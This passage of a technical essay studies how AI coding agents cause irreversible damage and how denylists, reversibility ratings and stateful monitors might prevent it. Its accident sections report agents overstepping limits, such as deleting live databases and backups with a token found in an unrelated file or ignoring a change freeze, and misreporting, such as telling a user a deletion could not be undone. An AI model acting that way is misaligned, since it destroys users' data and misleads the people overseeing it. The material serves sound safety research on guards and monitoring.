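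Blaming the last step gives a clear answer in each case, and it is useful for prevention, because a guard that stops the last step prevents the harm. But which step is last depends on the order. In the storage example, the loss is the same whether the drop or the retention change comes last. A guard needs information about the earlier steps to recognise the one that completes the harm, so this version of the objection no longer supports the claim that better classification of single commands would be enough.

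In some cases, a fault can be found only by comparing runs, because even a complete record of one run contains no faulty step. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose a busy slot is an ordinary meeting in one run and a confidential job interview in another, and the assistant offers a different free time in each. Both offers are allowed. But if the assistant's choice depends on the reason for the busy slot, someone who receives enough offers could learn something the user meant to keep private.

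The loss in the storage example is also hard to trace to a single step. It becomes final one day after the agent drops the column, when the database system deletes the last useful snapshot on schedule. The agent issues no command at that moment and may have finished its work hours earlier, so there is no tool call left to block. Until the snapshot is deleted, a technician could still restore the column.

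## What do recorded accidents show?

The storage example is invented, but many people have published accounts of agents destroying their data. In most of the accidents that can be reconstructed in some detail, a single mistaken action did the damage. A smaller number were cases of composed harm. In both groups, the action that destroyed the data often destroyed the backup too.

### The PocketOS database

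PocketOS makes software for car rental companies to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway.

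To do this, the agent needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway's tokens were not limited to one purpose, so this one could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway one web request. Nine seconds later the live database was gone, and so were its backups, because Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume.

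No software check stopped the agent from reading the file or sending the request, and Railway accepted the token. The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't asked for, but only as text in the prompt. A typical denylist would not have helped, because programming agents send web requests all the time and only the name of a Railway function inside this one showed that it would delete anything. A rule against that function would have blocked the request, but Crane didn't know that the token could delete volumes, so he had little reason to write one.

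The same deletion would have been reversible if someone had made it on Railway's website. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) explains that customers who deleted a volume there could undo it within 48 hours, while a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Another customer had lost a database this way on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the website. A week after the PocketOS accident, Railway extended the window to requests from programs.

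Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the company got its data back two days after the deletion. A copy had evidently survived somewhere the company could not access. Crane wrote his account before the recovery, so anyone who relies on it alone will overestimate the final loss.

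### Live databases treated as disposable

In July 2026, a developer described on Reddit how Claude Opus 5 wiped the database of a personal website in about ten minutes. Antipov (2026) retells the post in Russian in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems in the database's structure.

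The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch database, which it empties and rebuilds, but the agent gave it the address of the live database. The command then emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from outdated instructions. Two tables disappeared because the instructions didn't mention them.

The developer had permitted everything the agent did. The agent's call deleted the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, though most of the information could be restored from backups and other sources. A denylist of the usual instructions for deleting data would have missed it because the call contained none of them. Antipov recommends asking for confirmation before any command from the same family of database tools. That would have interrupted this call, but also much of the work the developer had asked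 for.

A better-known accident a year earlier, in July 2025, had a similar cause. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, a service for building applications. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, given eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction to the model, so the agent could still write to the database, and it ran destructive commands after some queries returned no results.

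SaaStr's staff had not realised that the development and preview versions of the application shared a database. A rule against deleting data would probably have prevented the accident if Replit had enforced it outside the model. But with only one database, the rule would also have blocked routine changes during development. According to Tom's Hardware, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

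The agent told Lemkin that the deletion could not be undone. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, according to Vanlightly. This is a good reason not to rely on an agent's account of its own accident. Crane published his agent's "confession" as evidence of why it had deleted the volume, but a model can produce a fluent explanation whether or not the explanation is correct.

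### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project on a Windows computer. The developer had asked the agent to try out repairs on a copy of the project, called the mirror, without touching the original. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that ten such tasks had gone well. For the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild the mirror.

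Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, describes how an agent deleted about 48,000 files from a project while refreshing a mirror copy of it. The agent found that the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote a new one to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The new script followed them into the original project and deleted what it found there. Its log listed 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror.

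The script went through more than 500 files a second, so nobody watching the screen could have stopped it in time to save much. The agent reported the mistake only after the script had finished, in a message that began with an instruction to the developer to stop and read.

The developer had asked for the mirror to be rebuilt, and deleting the old one was a reasonable way to start. A denylist would almost certainly have let the call through, because the text of the call contained only an instruction to run a script. The loss lasted because the project's version history was stored inside the project folder, and the script deleted most of it too. InternetUA reports that the index survived, so the version-control tool could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine.

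This is the least certain of the four accidents. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the account comes from one Reddit post that is no longer online. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost.

### Accidents that a list could have stopped

Some agents have done great damage with the command that someone writing a list of dangerous commands would think of first. On 8 December 2025, a Mac user posted *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*. The user had asked Claude Code to tidy up an old project. The agent ran the standard command for deleting folders on three project folders and, by mistake, on the user's home folder, which holds nearly all of a person's documents and settings. Docker reported that the post drew more than 1,500 upvotes within hours.

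A rule against deleting the home folder would have stopped this command and blocked almost no legitimate work. Similar accidents continued in 2026. In one, the agent mistook a home folder for a temporary backup, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. In another, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, two uses of the same variable name conflicted. A list is less likely to catch that kind of mistake, because a command containing a variable may not show which folder it will delete.

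An accident in February 2026 is evidence in favor of lists of dangerous commands, even though the harm came from a combination of steps. Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online platform for data engineering courses, describes it in his alexeyondata newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He wanted to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file.

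Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and started creating duplicates of existing resources. He stopped it and asked Claude Code to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old files across so that the agent could compare them with the new resources. The agent unpacked them, which replaced the current state file with the old one, and then ran Terraform's command for destroying everything in the state file. The command would have removed duplicates if the current file had still been in place. Instead, it removed the course platform, including 2.5 years of students' work and the automatic database snapshots.

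Replacing the state file did no damage by itself, and the destroy command would have been a sensible way to clean up if the file had not been replaced. But that command is rarely part of routine work on a live system, so many teams would put it on a denylist, and that one entry would have saved the platform. A rule requiring the agent to ask for approval might not have, because Grigorev saw the agent announce what it was about to do, thought it sounded logical and let it continue.

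AWS found a snapshot that didn't appear in Grigorev's account and restored the database after 24 hours. Fortune (2026) attributes the accident to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. He also writes that Claude had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he declined, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

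### Ordinary steps that combined badly

Two other accidents involved no command that a list would plausibly forbid. One developer had ten Claude Code sessions working on the same project at once, according to the newsletter spikelab. All ten shared the index, a file in which the version-control tool Git lists what the next saved version will contain. The index got corrupted, probably because two sessions changed it at the same moment. When another session added a file, Git created a new index containing only that file. A version saved from such an index records every other file in the project as deleted. Adding files and saving versions are among the safest things a programming agent does, and this damage could happen without any session making a mistake.

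The other accident happened in July 2025 to Anurag Gupta, who was trying out Google's agent, Gemini CLI. The agent explained that its command to create a new folder had probably failed without an error message, and that it had then moved his files into the folder that didn't exist. It could not find them afterwards. If that explanation is right, the harm came from not checking that one harmless step had worked before taking the next.

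A backup can also fail because one command reaches both copies. *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, by buildersitch, describes an agent that rewrote a project's version history after a backup branch had been set up. The rewrite covered every branch, so it changed the backup too, and only 7 of about 32 saved versions remained. The author recovered the code from Claude Code's session logs, which nobody had intended as a backup.

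### Anthropic's internal examples

Companies also record accidents internally, and Anthropic has published several examples from its log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, or parallel versions of a project, from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token for GitHub, a site for storing code, to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to the model taking more initiative than the user intended.

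Anthropic describes the steps in a case like the first. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A denylist could refuse all deletions on the server. A denylist for the other two examples would be harder to write, because uploading files and changing a database's structure are normal parts of the job. The same is true of another case in the log, in which a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. That job could have belonged to someone else, and the command's text would not have shown this.

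Anthropic doesn't say how much damage these actions did or whether anyone repaired it. The examples are still useful because the company collected them from its own staff's work, so they don't depend on an angry customer posting about them.

### A study of 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest collection of such accidents and also describes a filesystem the team built to prevent them. The collection has 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the whole set, and then reviewed its labels.

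Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw without showing that it caused harm. Among the 207 reports of harm or attacks, agents overwrote files in 44%, deleted them in 39%, and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42% of cases, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on.

Where the report made the outcome clear, 40% of losses were permanent, 29% took considerable effort to repair and 31% were easy to reverse. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

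Zhong and colleagues also assigned causes to all 290 reports. One report can have several.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| An existing guard failed to prevent the action or got in the way of legitimate work | 147 |
| The model chose a wrong action | 130 |
| A fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| The model did not follow its instructions | 56 |
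| The approval request did not show what the command would do | 31 |
| The model followed instructions planted by an attacker | 21 |

The first row includes 52 reports, or 18% of the total, in which a filter judged a command by its text and missed its effect. These reports are direct evidence of the weakness in denylists, but 18% is not the rate at which denylists fail. People report harmful commands that a list let through, but when a list blocks one, the user usually carries on without reporting it. Near misses that a person happened to catch usually go unreported too.

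The 40% figure for permanent losses is probably too high for accidents in general, since someone who restores a file in a minute has little reason to write about it. Some reports may also describe a loss as permanent when it was later repaired, as Crane's post did. The counts can't be used to rank products either. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but the difference may only reflect how many people use each one and where they complain.

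Owners and vendors also disagree about causes. Crane blamed Cursor's safeguards and Railway's design, while Railway, in its statement, pointed to a long-lived token left on a developer's machine. Many Reddit users blamed the developer who lost 48,000 files for not keeping proper backups. Sometimes the agent did not cause the damage. In one widely discussed complaint, a user accused Claude Code of repeatedly wiping unsaved work, then found that the cause was a tool he had built.

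### Composed harm or single mistakes?

Nine of the accidents above are described in enough detail to classify. Five look like single mistakes: the two databases treated as disposable, the 48,000 files, the Mac user's home folder and the rewritten version history. Grigorev's platform, the ten parallel sessions and Gupta's missing files look like composed harm. PocketOS could go in either group, because the request to delete the volume was destructive by itself, but the agent could send it only because it had earlier found a token meant for something else.

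Anthropic's examples of the deleted branches, the uploaded token and the live database also seem to be single mistakes, though the descriptions are short. Zhong and colleagues had no category for combinations of permitted steps, so we can't determine from their 290 reports how common composed harm is.

On this evidence, an operator should deal with single destructive actions first, and a short denylist would help with some of them. But the public record probably understates composed harm. In Zhong and colleagues' study, users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the cases where the timing was known, and a sudden loss is easy to report when the agent's command is still on the screen. None of the nine accidents closely resembles the storage example, where nobody noticed the loss until it was permanent. A finance team that finds a column missing at the end of a quarter may never learn that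 an agent deleted it.

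## Does irreversibility belong to the command or to its context?

At the time of the PocketOS accident, Railway's customers could undo a volume deletion made on its website, but not the same deletion requested by a program. If irreversibility belongs to the command, someone can rate each command once for every guard to use, but if it depends on circumstances, a guard has to check them each time.

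### How planning theory defines it

Automated planning is the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. In *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008) look for actions that return an agent to the state it was in before its latest actions.

*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) defines reversibility formally. A state s is the set of facts that are true. An action a can run when its preconditions hold. It then deletes some facts and adds others, so the new state is a[s] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). The action is reversible in s if some sequence π of available actions restores s, so that π[a[s]] = s. It is universally reversible if this holds in every state where the action can run, and uniformly reversible if the same sequence π works in all the states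 under consideration.

Suppose an agent makes a file read-only. If the file was writable before, making it writable again restores the earlier state. If it was already read-only, the command changed nothing, so the correct undo is to do nothing. The action is reversible in both cases, but no single undo plan works for both, because the file looks the same afterwards.

More generally, if an action a turns two different states s₁ and s₂ into the same state (a[s₁] = a[s₂]), any fixed plan run afterward gives the same result for both, so it can restore only one of them. Undoing the action therefore requires knowing which state came before. Eiter, Erdem and Faber point out in *On Reversing Actions* that this makes undoing different from ordinary planning, because the state to return to is generally unknown. A saved copy of the earlier state provides that information.

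A safety label usually covers a command with any arguments, such as deleting whichever file the agent names. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues study such actions in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (2026). They prove that one undo plan can work for all arguments and states only if the action's preconditions fix every fact that the action and the plan touch. Loading a package onto a truck can meet this condition, since unloading the same package at the same place always reverses it. Overwriting a file doesn't meet it, because the command runs regardless of what the file contained. They also show that the reversibility of such actions is undecidable in its most general form, meaning that no procedure determines it correctly in every case.

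Undoing an action can also depend on luck. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) calls an action weakly reversible if undoing it may succeed, and strongly reversible if undoing it is guaranteed to succeed eventually. In the paper's example, someone airs a room by opening the door and the window. Closing the window afterwards may break it, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. If the door was closed to begin with, and the window can't break once the door is closed, the person can always restore the room by closing the door first. If an operator relies on an untested backup to undo an action, that action is at best weakly reversible.

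### One Git command, two outcomes

Git's hard reset makes the files in a project match a saved version and discards whatever differs. Suppose an agent uses it to return a project to yesterday's version. If Git has already saved every change, another reset brings today's version back. But if a developer has spent the afternoon making edits that Git has never stored, the same command erases them and Git cannot restore them.

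In planning terms, the hard reset is reversible in clean states but not universally reversible. Other facts also affect whether it can be undone. If the computer made a disk snapshot ten minutes before the reset, the developer can recover most of the afternoon's work from it. Even on a clean copy, Git eventually discards versions that nothing refers to any more, so a developer who waits months may be too late to recover them. A guard could check for unsaved edits with one quick read-only command, but finding out about disk snapshots would be harder.

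### When is a state recoverable?

The planning definition requires only that an undo sequence exists. In practice, somebody has to be able to carry it out. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

- Someone has recorded the prior state in full.
- The person or agent responsible already has the authority to write it back, without help from anyone else.
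- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log that lists which records an agent deleted, for example, is no help if it omits their contents.

When Grigorev's agent destroyed his course platform, whether the deletion could be reversed depended on who had the authority to restore the data. AWS held a snapshot that didn't appear in his account, so AWS could undo the deletion but Grigorev could not.

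Recovery also takes time and money. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, add a budget to the planning definition. In their example, a shopping agent places an order, and undoing this means getting back to a cart with the item in it. Every step costs 1, except returning an item that has shipped, which costs 10. Before the order ships, the agent can cancel it, search for the item and add it to the cart again for 3. After it ships, the same result costs 12. The item may also become unavailable before the agent gets it into the cart, which forces another search, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that a human should approve an action when its recovery cost can't be guaranteed to stay within an acceptable limit.

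An exact return to the earlier state is often unnecessary. *Supporting Undoability in System Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) notes that restarting a stopped cloud machine does not exactly reverse the stop, because properties such as a dynamic network address may be impossible to restore. Whether this matters depends on the user. Most people wouldn't notice a new address, but a business partner's firewall might admit only the old one. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) accordingly defines a weaker property, rectifiability, which requires only reaching a state at least as good as the earlier one.

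A state is recoverable if someone with the authority to act can still restore what matters, in time and at acceptable cost. A system can become unrecoverable without any new command, as in the storage example, where the last useful snapshot expired on schedule.

### The case for labelling commands

A fixed label is quick to apply and consistent, while checking the circumstances takes time and the guard's information about them can be wrong. In the PocketOS case, a guard that rated every volume deletion irreversible would have been right, but one that first checked for backups might have found some and allowed the deletion, even though the backups were inside the volume and would be deleted with it.

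A command that is reversible only in some states can also be rated by its worst state, so that the label never understates the danger. Rules that check the command's arguments can then lower the rating for particular harmless forms. For many commands the state hardly matters, since an action such as reading a local file changes nothing on any machine.

Planning theory offers a stronger argument for labels. Daum and colleagues prove that an agent can always return to its starting state if and only if every action is undoable in every state the agent can reach. After ten such actions, it can undo the tenth, then the ninth, and so on back to the start. Weber and colleagues say that if their check finds a set of cloud operations undoable, any sequence of calls to them can be undone. If every permitted action were correctly labeled "reversible" in all reachable states, no sequence of them could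 do irreversible harm, and the guard wouldn't need a record of earlier actions.

A series of actions can cause irreversible harm even if each one is labeled reversible, when those labels are true only in the usual state. In the storage example, each action could be undone in the usual state but not in every state the agent could reach, so the guarantee didn't apply.

The guarantee also assumes that nobody else changes the system and that undo plans don't expire. Few actions on a live system meet this standard. Weber and colleagues' checker can run in advance or just before an operation. The advance check examines every situation the model allows. It took 11 seconds to solve 1,330 planning problems for 35 operations, and operators can reuse the result. But Weber and colleagues call this check much stronger than needed, because it covers situations that may never occur. The check just before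 an operation considers only the current situation, so it gives the answer the operator needs, but it delays the operation while it collects information about the system. An operator could sensibly label whatever passes the advance check as reversible and look up the current state for everything else.

### 536 tools on five levels

Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to rate 536 tools from 20 MCP servers on the five levels below. Sufi later reviewed a sample of the ratings.

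| Level | Meaning | Tools | Ratings Sufi matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside changes | 333 | 28 of 34 |
| Restorable | The agent can restore the recorded prior state, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 | 1 of 31 |
| Compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | 18 | 5 of 16 |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | 11 of 33 |
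| Irreversible | Nobody can recall or make good the consequence | 115 | 30 of 34 |

A tool gets the level of its most serious effect, and a tool the software doesn't recognise counts as irreversible. For some tools, the software also checks the arguments and lowers the level for narrowly defined safe uses. Waghmare and Sufi advise against lowering it merely because an obviously dangerous word is absent. The software applied its rules as written in all 738 checks, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from those same rules. The result therefore shows that the software works as designed, not that the ratings are right.

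MCP servers can already publish hints about their tools, such as whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their levels for the 481 comparable tools and found that 118 differed from the registry's ratings. The hints gave a higher level for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. If an agent had to ask before any action rated compensable or worse, using the hints instead of the registry would change its behavior for 61 tools. It would skip the question for 20 tools that require it under the registry's ratings, and ask it for 41 that don't. Ten tools labelled read-only in the hints are irreversible according to the registry. Since the registry's own ratings are drafts, the comparison shows that two reasonable ways of labelling a tool often give different results, but not which is correct.

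Sufi's review gives more reason for doubt. He rated 148 tools and left two unrated for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry for 75, were higher for 67 and lower for six. The review was not independent, because he is a co-author and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. The sample also heavily overrepresented the middle levels. If it were weighted to match the registry's mix, about 74% of ratings would match instead of 51%.

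Most of the disagreements are in the middle of the scale. For tools with no effect or irreversible effects, Sufi matched 58 of 68 ratings, or 85%. For the three levels in between, he matched 17 of 80, or 21%. He agreed with only one of the 31 ratings of "restorable", which lets an agent act first and notify the user afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences partly to assumptions about whether an outsider could observe the change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether a possible failure should count. These are all facts about the context. The review suggests that a label works well for tools whose effects barely depend on context, but that for other tools it hides assumptions that even its authors disagree about.

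### Trying the undo

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether particular undo procedures work. In the file tests, an agent edited a file, and in some cases a person edited it afterward. Restoring a full saved copy always brought back the original text, but it also erased the person's work in all eight tests that included a later edit. A merge, which compares versions and removes only the agent's changes, kept the person's edit when it was in a different paragraph. When both edits touched the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

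The Git tests produced a worse result. An agent saved a version, and a procedure then undid this by moving the project back one version. This normally worked, but if a colleague had saved another version in the meantime, the undo removed the colleague's version from the branch and left the agent's in place. If the agent had saved its version in the middle of a merge, the undo also lost Git's record that a merge was under way.

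SQLite, a small database program, gave similar results. Deleting a table that the agent had just created usually restored the database, though with one type of table an empty internal table stayed behind. If someone had added a row to the new table, deleting the table destroyed that row, even though the database then matched its original state exactly. SQLite's own rollback couldn't undo a change to existing data, because the tool made the change permanent before returning. Writing the old values back worked if the researchers had saved them and nobody had changed the row since.

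Whether closing a browser tab could be undone depended on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a simple text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was not restored in any of the three.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often undo fails in ordinary use. But one exception is enough to refute a label that is supposed to hold in every state. The tests also reveal a gap in the planning definition, which counts an exact return to the earlier state as success even if that destroys work other people have since done on a shared system.

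### In which state, and for whom?

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing; reversible actions, which have an exact inverse; compensable actions, whose effects can be acceptably remedied by a further step, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee; and irreversible actions, which have no practical remedy. One of their examples of an irreversible action is deleting unique data without a backup. But the command doesn't specify whether the data is unique or backed up, because those are facts about the system's state. They also give creating and deleting a file as a reversible pair. Deleting a new file does undo its creation, but creating a file undoes a deletion only if someone has kept the contents.

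Zhai and colleagues then calculate a "reversibility ratio", the share of a task's tools that are reversible or change nothing. They treat it as known before the task begins. A task with nine reversible tools and one irreversible tool has a ratio of 0.9, whether the agent uses the irreversible tool once or fifty times. Because the ratio is fixed in advance, it also stays the same if the agent deletes a backup during the task.

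*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) takes state into account, since one of its five tiers counts an action as reversible only if a stated condition holds at that moment. Before a call that changes data, its guard searches for a sequence that would undo the call and scores that sequence by its weakest step. If the score is below 0.8, the guard blocks the call. In simulated customer service for an airline, this raised the average task score for four of six models, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across three industries, however, task scores rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and industry, and in retail they often fell. Task scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, but they suggest that blocking every action without a good undo can get in the way of what customers want.

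Under the formal definition, reversibility depends on both the state and the available actions. Whether the Git reset is reversible depends on the state it runs in, while for Grigorev's database the answer depends on who is acting, since that determines which actions are available. A claim that a deletion is irreversible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies in which state and for whom.

Irreversibility can be treated as a property of an action if the action is described in enough detail. For example, deleting a volume together with its only backups is always irreversible. But a guard receives only the command and has to look up the other facts to determine whether that description fits. Whether irreversibility belongs to the command or to its context is therefore partly a question of wording, and the practical issue is which facts the guard needs.

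The operator also has to decide whose ability to undo an action counts. A guard based only on what the agent itself could restore will stop many deletions that an administrator could reverse in minutes, while one based on everything the vendor's staff might manage will allow deletions that can't be undone without help the vendor may never give. The most sensible standard is probably what the person who would have to do the recovery could restore with their current access.

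### Disclosure

Disclosure is the hardest case for the view that irreversibility depends on context. Once a stranger has read a customer's medical record, neither a backup nor an administrator can undo the disclosure. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that cancelling a tool call doesn't remove copied data, and recommends describing undo by its consequences as well as by the command. Waghmare and Sufi rate deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. Their rules never let an operator lower this rating, although an operator can lower other ratings for a stated reason.

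Brown and Patterson (2003) made a similar distinction for email servers in *Undo for Operators*. Their system rewinds a server, lets an operator repair it and then replays the users' actions. The repair may change or remove messages. They consider this acceptable, even desirable, for messages that no outside observer has seen, but inconsistencies in messages that someone has already read need special handling.

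A few disclosures can be remedied. If an agent leaks a password, the company can prevent harm by replacing it before anyone uses it, but it can't replace a customer's diagnosis. It is also unclear what counts as disclosure, because many ordinary changes send somebody a notification. Waghmare and Sufi ignore these incidental notifications when they rate a change, and acknowledge that the distinction needs clearer guidance.

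Disclosure is therefore the best candidate for something that can be labeled irreversible almost everywhere, but it is an effect, and whether a command has that effect depends on context. For example, the complaints agent could use the same command to post harmless opening hours in the contractors' channel or to leak a customer's address there.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that considers some of this context. They took 2,158 recorded runs from two existing benchmarks, all by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and calculated where different guards would have stopped to ask for approval. A simple guard asked for approval before actions that change something. A session-aware guard also treated any call that could send data out as irreversible once the agent had read data, unless the destination was on an allowlist. The benchmarks recorded a successful attack in 47 runs, and they could link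 29 of these attacks to a particular action. The session-aware guard would have stopped at that action in all 29 runs, and the simple guard in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the session-aware guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple guard.

All 11 additional catches depend on Waghmare and Sufi's choice to treat fetching a web page as a possible way for data to leave. They made this choice because a request can carry information to the site that receives it. When they counted web fetches as ordinary reads, the session-aware guard also caught only 18 of 29. The 11 runs all came from a simulated workplace chat, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other work. The registry lists fetching a page as having no effect. Under the guard's rules, the same fetch becomes irreversible once the agent has read something it could leak, so the guard has to track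 what the agent did earlier in the session.

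## What must a monitor remember to catch a harmful sequence?

In the storage example, a guard could have saved the column by recording just one extra fact, that the agent had already shortened the retention period. A denylist can't do this because it keeps no record between calls. In computer security, a monitor is a guard that can keep such a record. It observes a program's steps in order and stops the program before a step that would break a rule. One stored bit is enough to catch some harmful sequences, but others require a clock, an inventory of backups, or a second run of the agent for comparison.

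### A state machine for the storage example

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes monitors as state machines. One example enforces the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The machine starts in a state that permits everything. When the program reads a file, the machine moves to a state with no transition for sending, so the monitor stops the program if it then tries to send a message. The session-aware guard that Waghmare and Sufi tested works much the same way, but asks for approval instead of stopping the agent.

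A machine for the storage example needs three states:

| State | Agent shortens retention | Agent drops a column | What else changes the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Allow, go to "short retention" | Allow, go to "recent drop" | Nothing |
| Short retention | Allow | Refuse | Retention returns to 30 days: go to "normal" |
| Recent drop | Refuse | Allow, restart the 30-day count | 30 days pass without a drop: go to "normal" |

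The "short retention" state catches the original order, in which the agent shortens snapshot retention before dropping the column, and the "recent drop" state catches the reverse order. The last snapshot containing the column expires 30 days after the drop, so shortening the retention period after that can do the column no further harm. The machine allows a drop once the agent has restored the 30-day setting, whereas a rule that refuses whichever action comes second would still block it.

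The machine works only if it recognises every drop and every retention change. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that whoever writes the rule must identify them all. Denylists are incomplete for the same reason. An operator can reduce this problem by placing the monitor at the database server, where a drop arrives as the same operation whichever program requested it.

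### What a monitor of one run can enforce

Schneider also asked which rules a monitor of this kind could enforce, however much memory it had. The monitor has access only to the steps the program has already taken and the one it is about to take, so it has no information about later steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances.

He proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation shows up at some definite point in a single trace. More exactly, a rule P is a safety property if every run σ that breaks it has a finite opening part that no continuation can repair:

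σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P

Here σ[..i] is the part of σ up to step i. The rule "Never drop a column while retention is short" is a safety property, because the forbidden drop happens at a definite step and no later action can make the sequence comply with the rule.

The requirement "the agent eventually tells the owner about every deletion" is not a safety property, because an agent that has not yet reported a deletion might still do so. No finite trace can prove a violation, and stopping the agent would only ensure that the report never comes. The operator can instead require the agent to report each deletion before doing anything else. Schneider makes a similar substitution for a shop. A monitor can't force the shop to deliver what a customer has paid for, but it can block the shop from doing anything else until it delivers.

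Monitors running together enforce all their rules at once, so an operator can write a small machine for each known hazard. Schneider also expected that the rules people care about in practice would need only modest memory. For example, the storage machine has to record the current retention period and the date of the last drop.

The theorem holds no matter what produces the steps, so it applies to agents and also to a learned judge that reads a single trace. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies Schneider's approach to tool calls and blocks a run at the first call that makes a violation permanent. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) checks rules about the order of calls while the model is still generating the next one.

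### Events a monitor can see but not stop

A monitor still cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A violation occurs at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent it by stopping the program, because time continues to pass.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes events a monitor can block from events it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation begins with an event it can block. For example, it can enforce a three-minute ban on logins after a failed login by refusing any new attempts, but it can't enforce a rule that every request receives an answer within three minutes, because the violation occurs when the time runs out, which the monitor can only observe.

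In the storage example, the loss becomes final when the database deletes an old snapshot on schedule. A monitor inside the database system might be able to delay that deletion, but one in the agent's harness can't, so it has to refuse an earlier step, while the loss is still avoidable. It will therefore stop some runs in which someone would have restored the 30-day setting in time.

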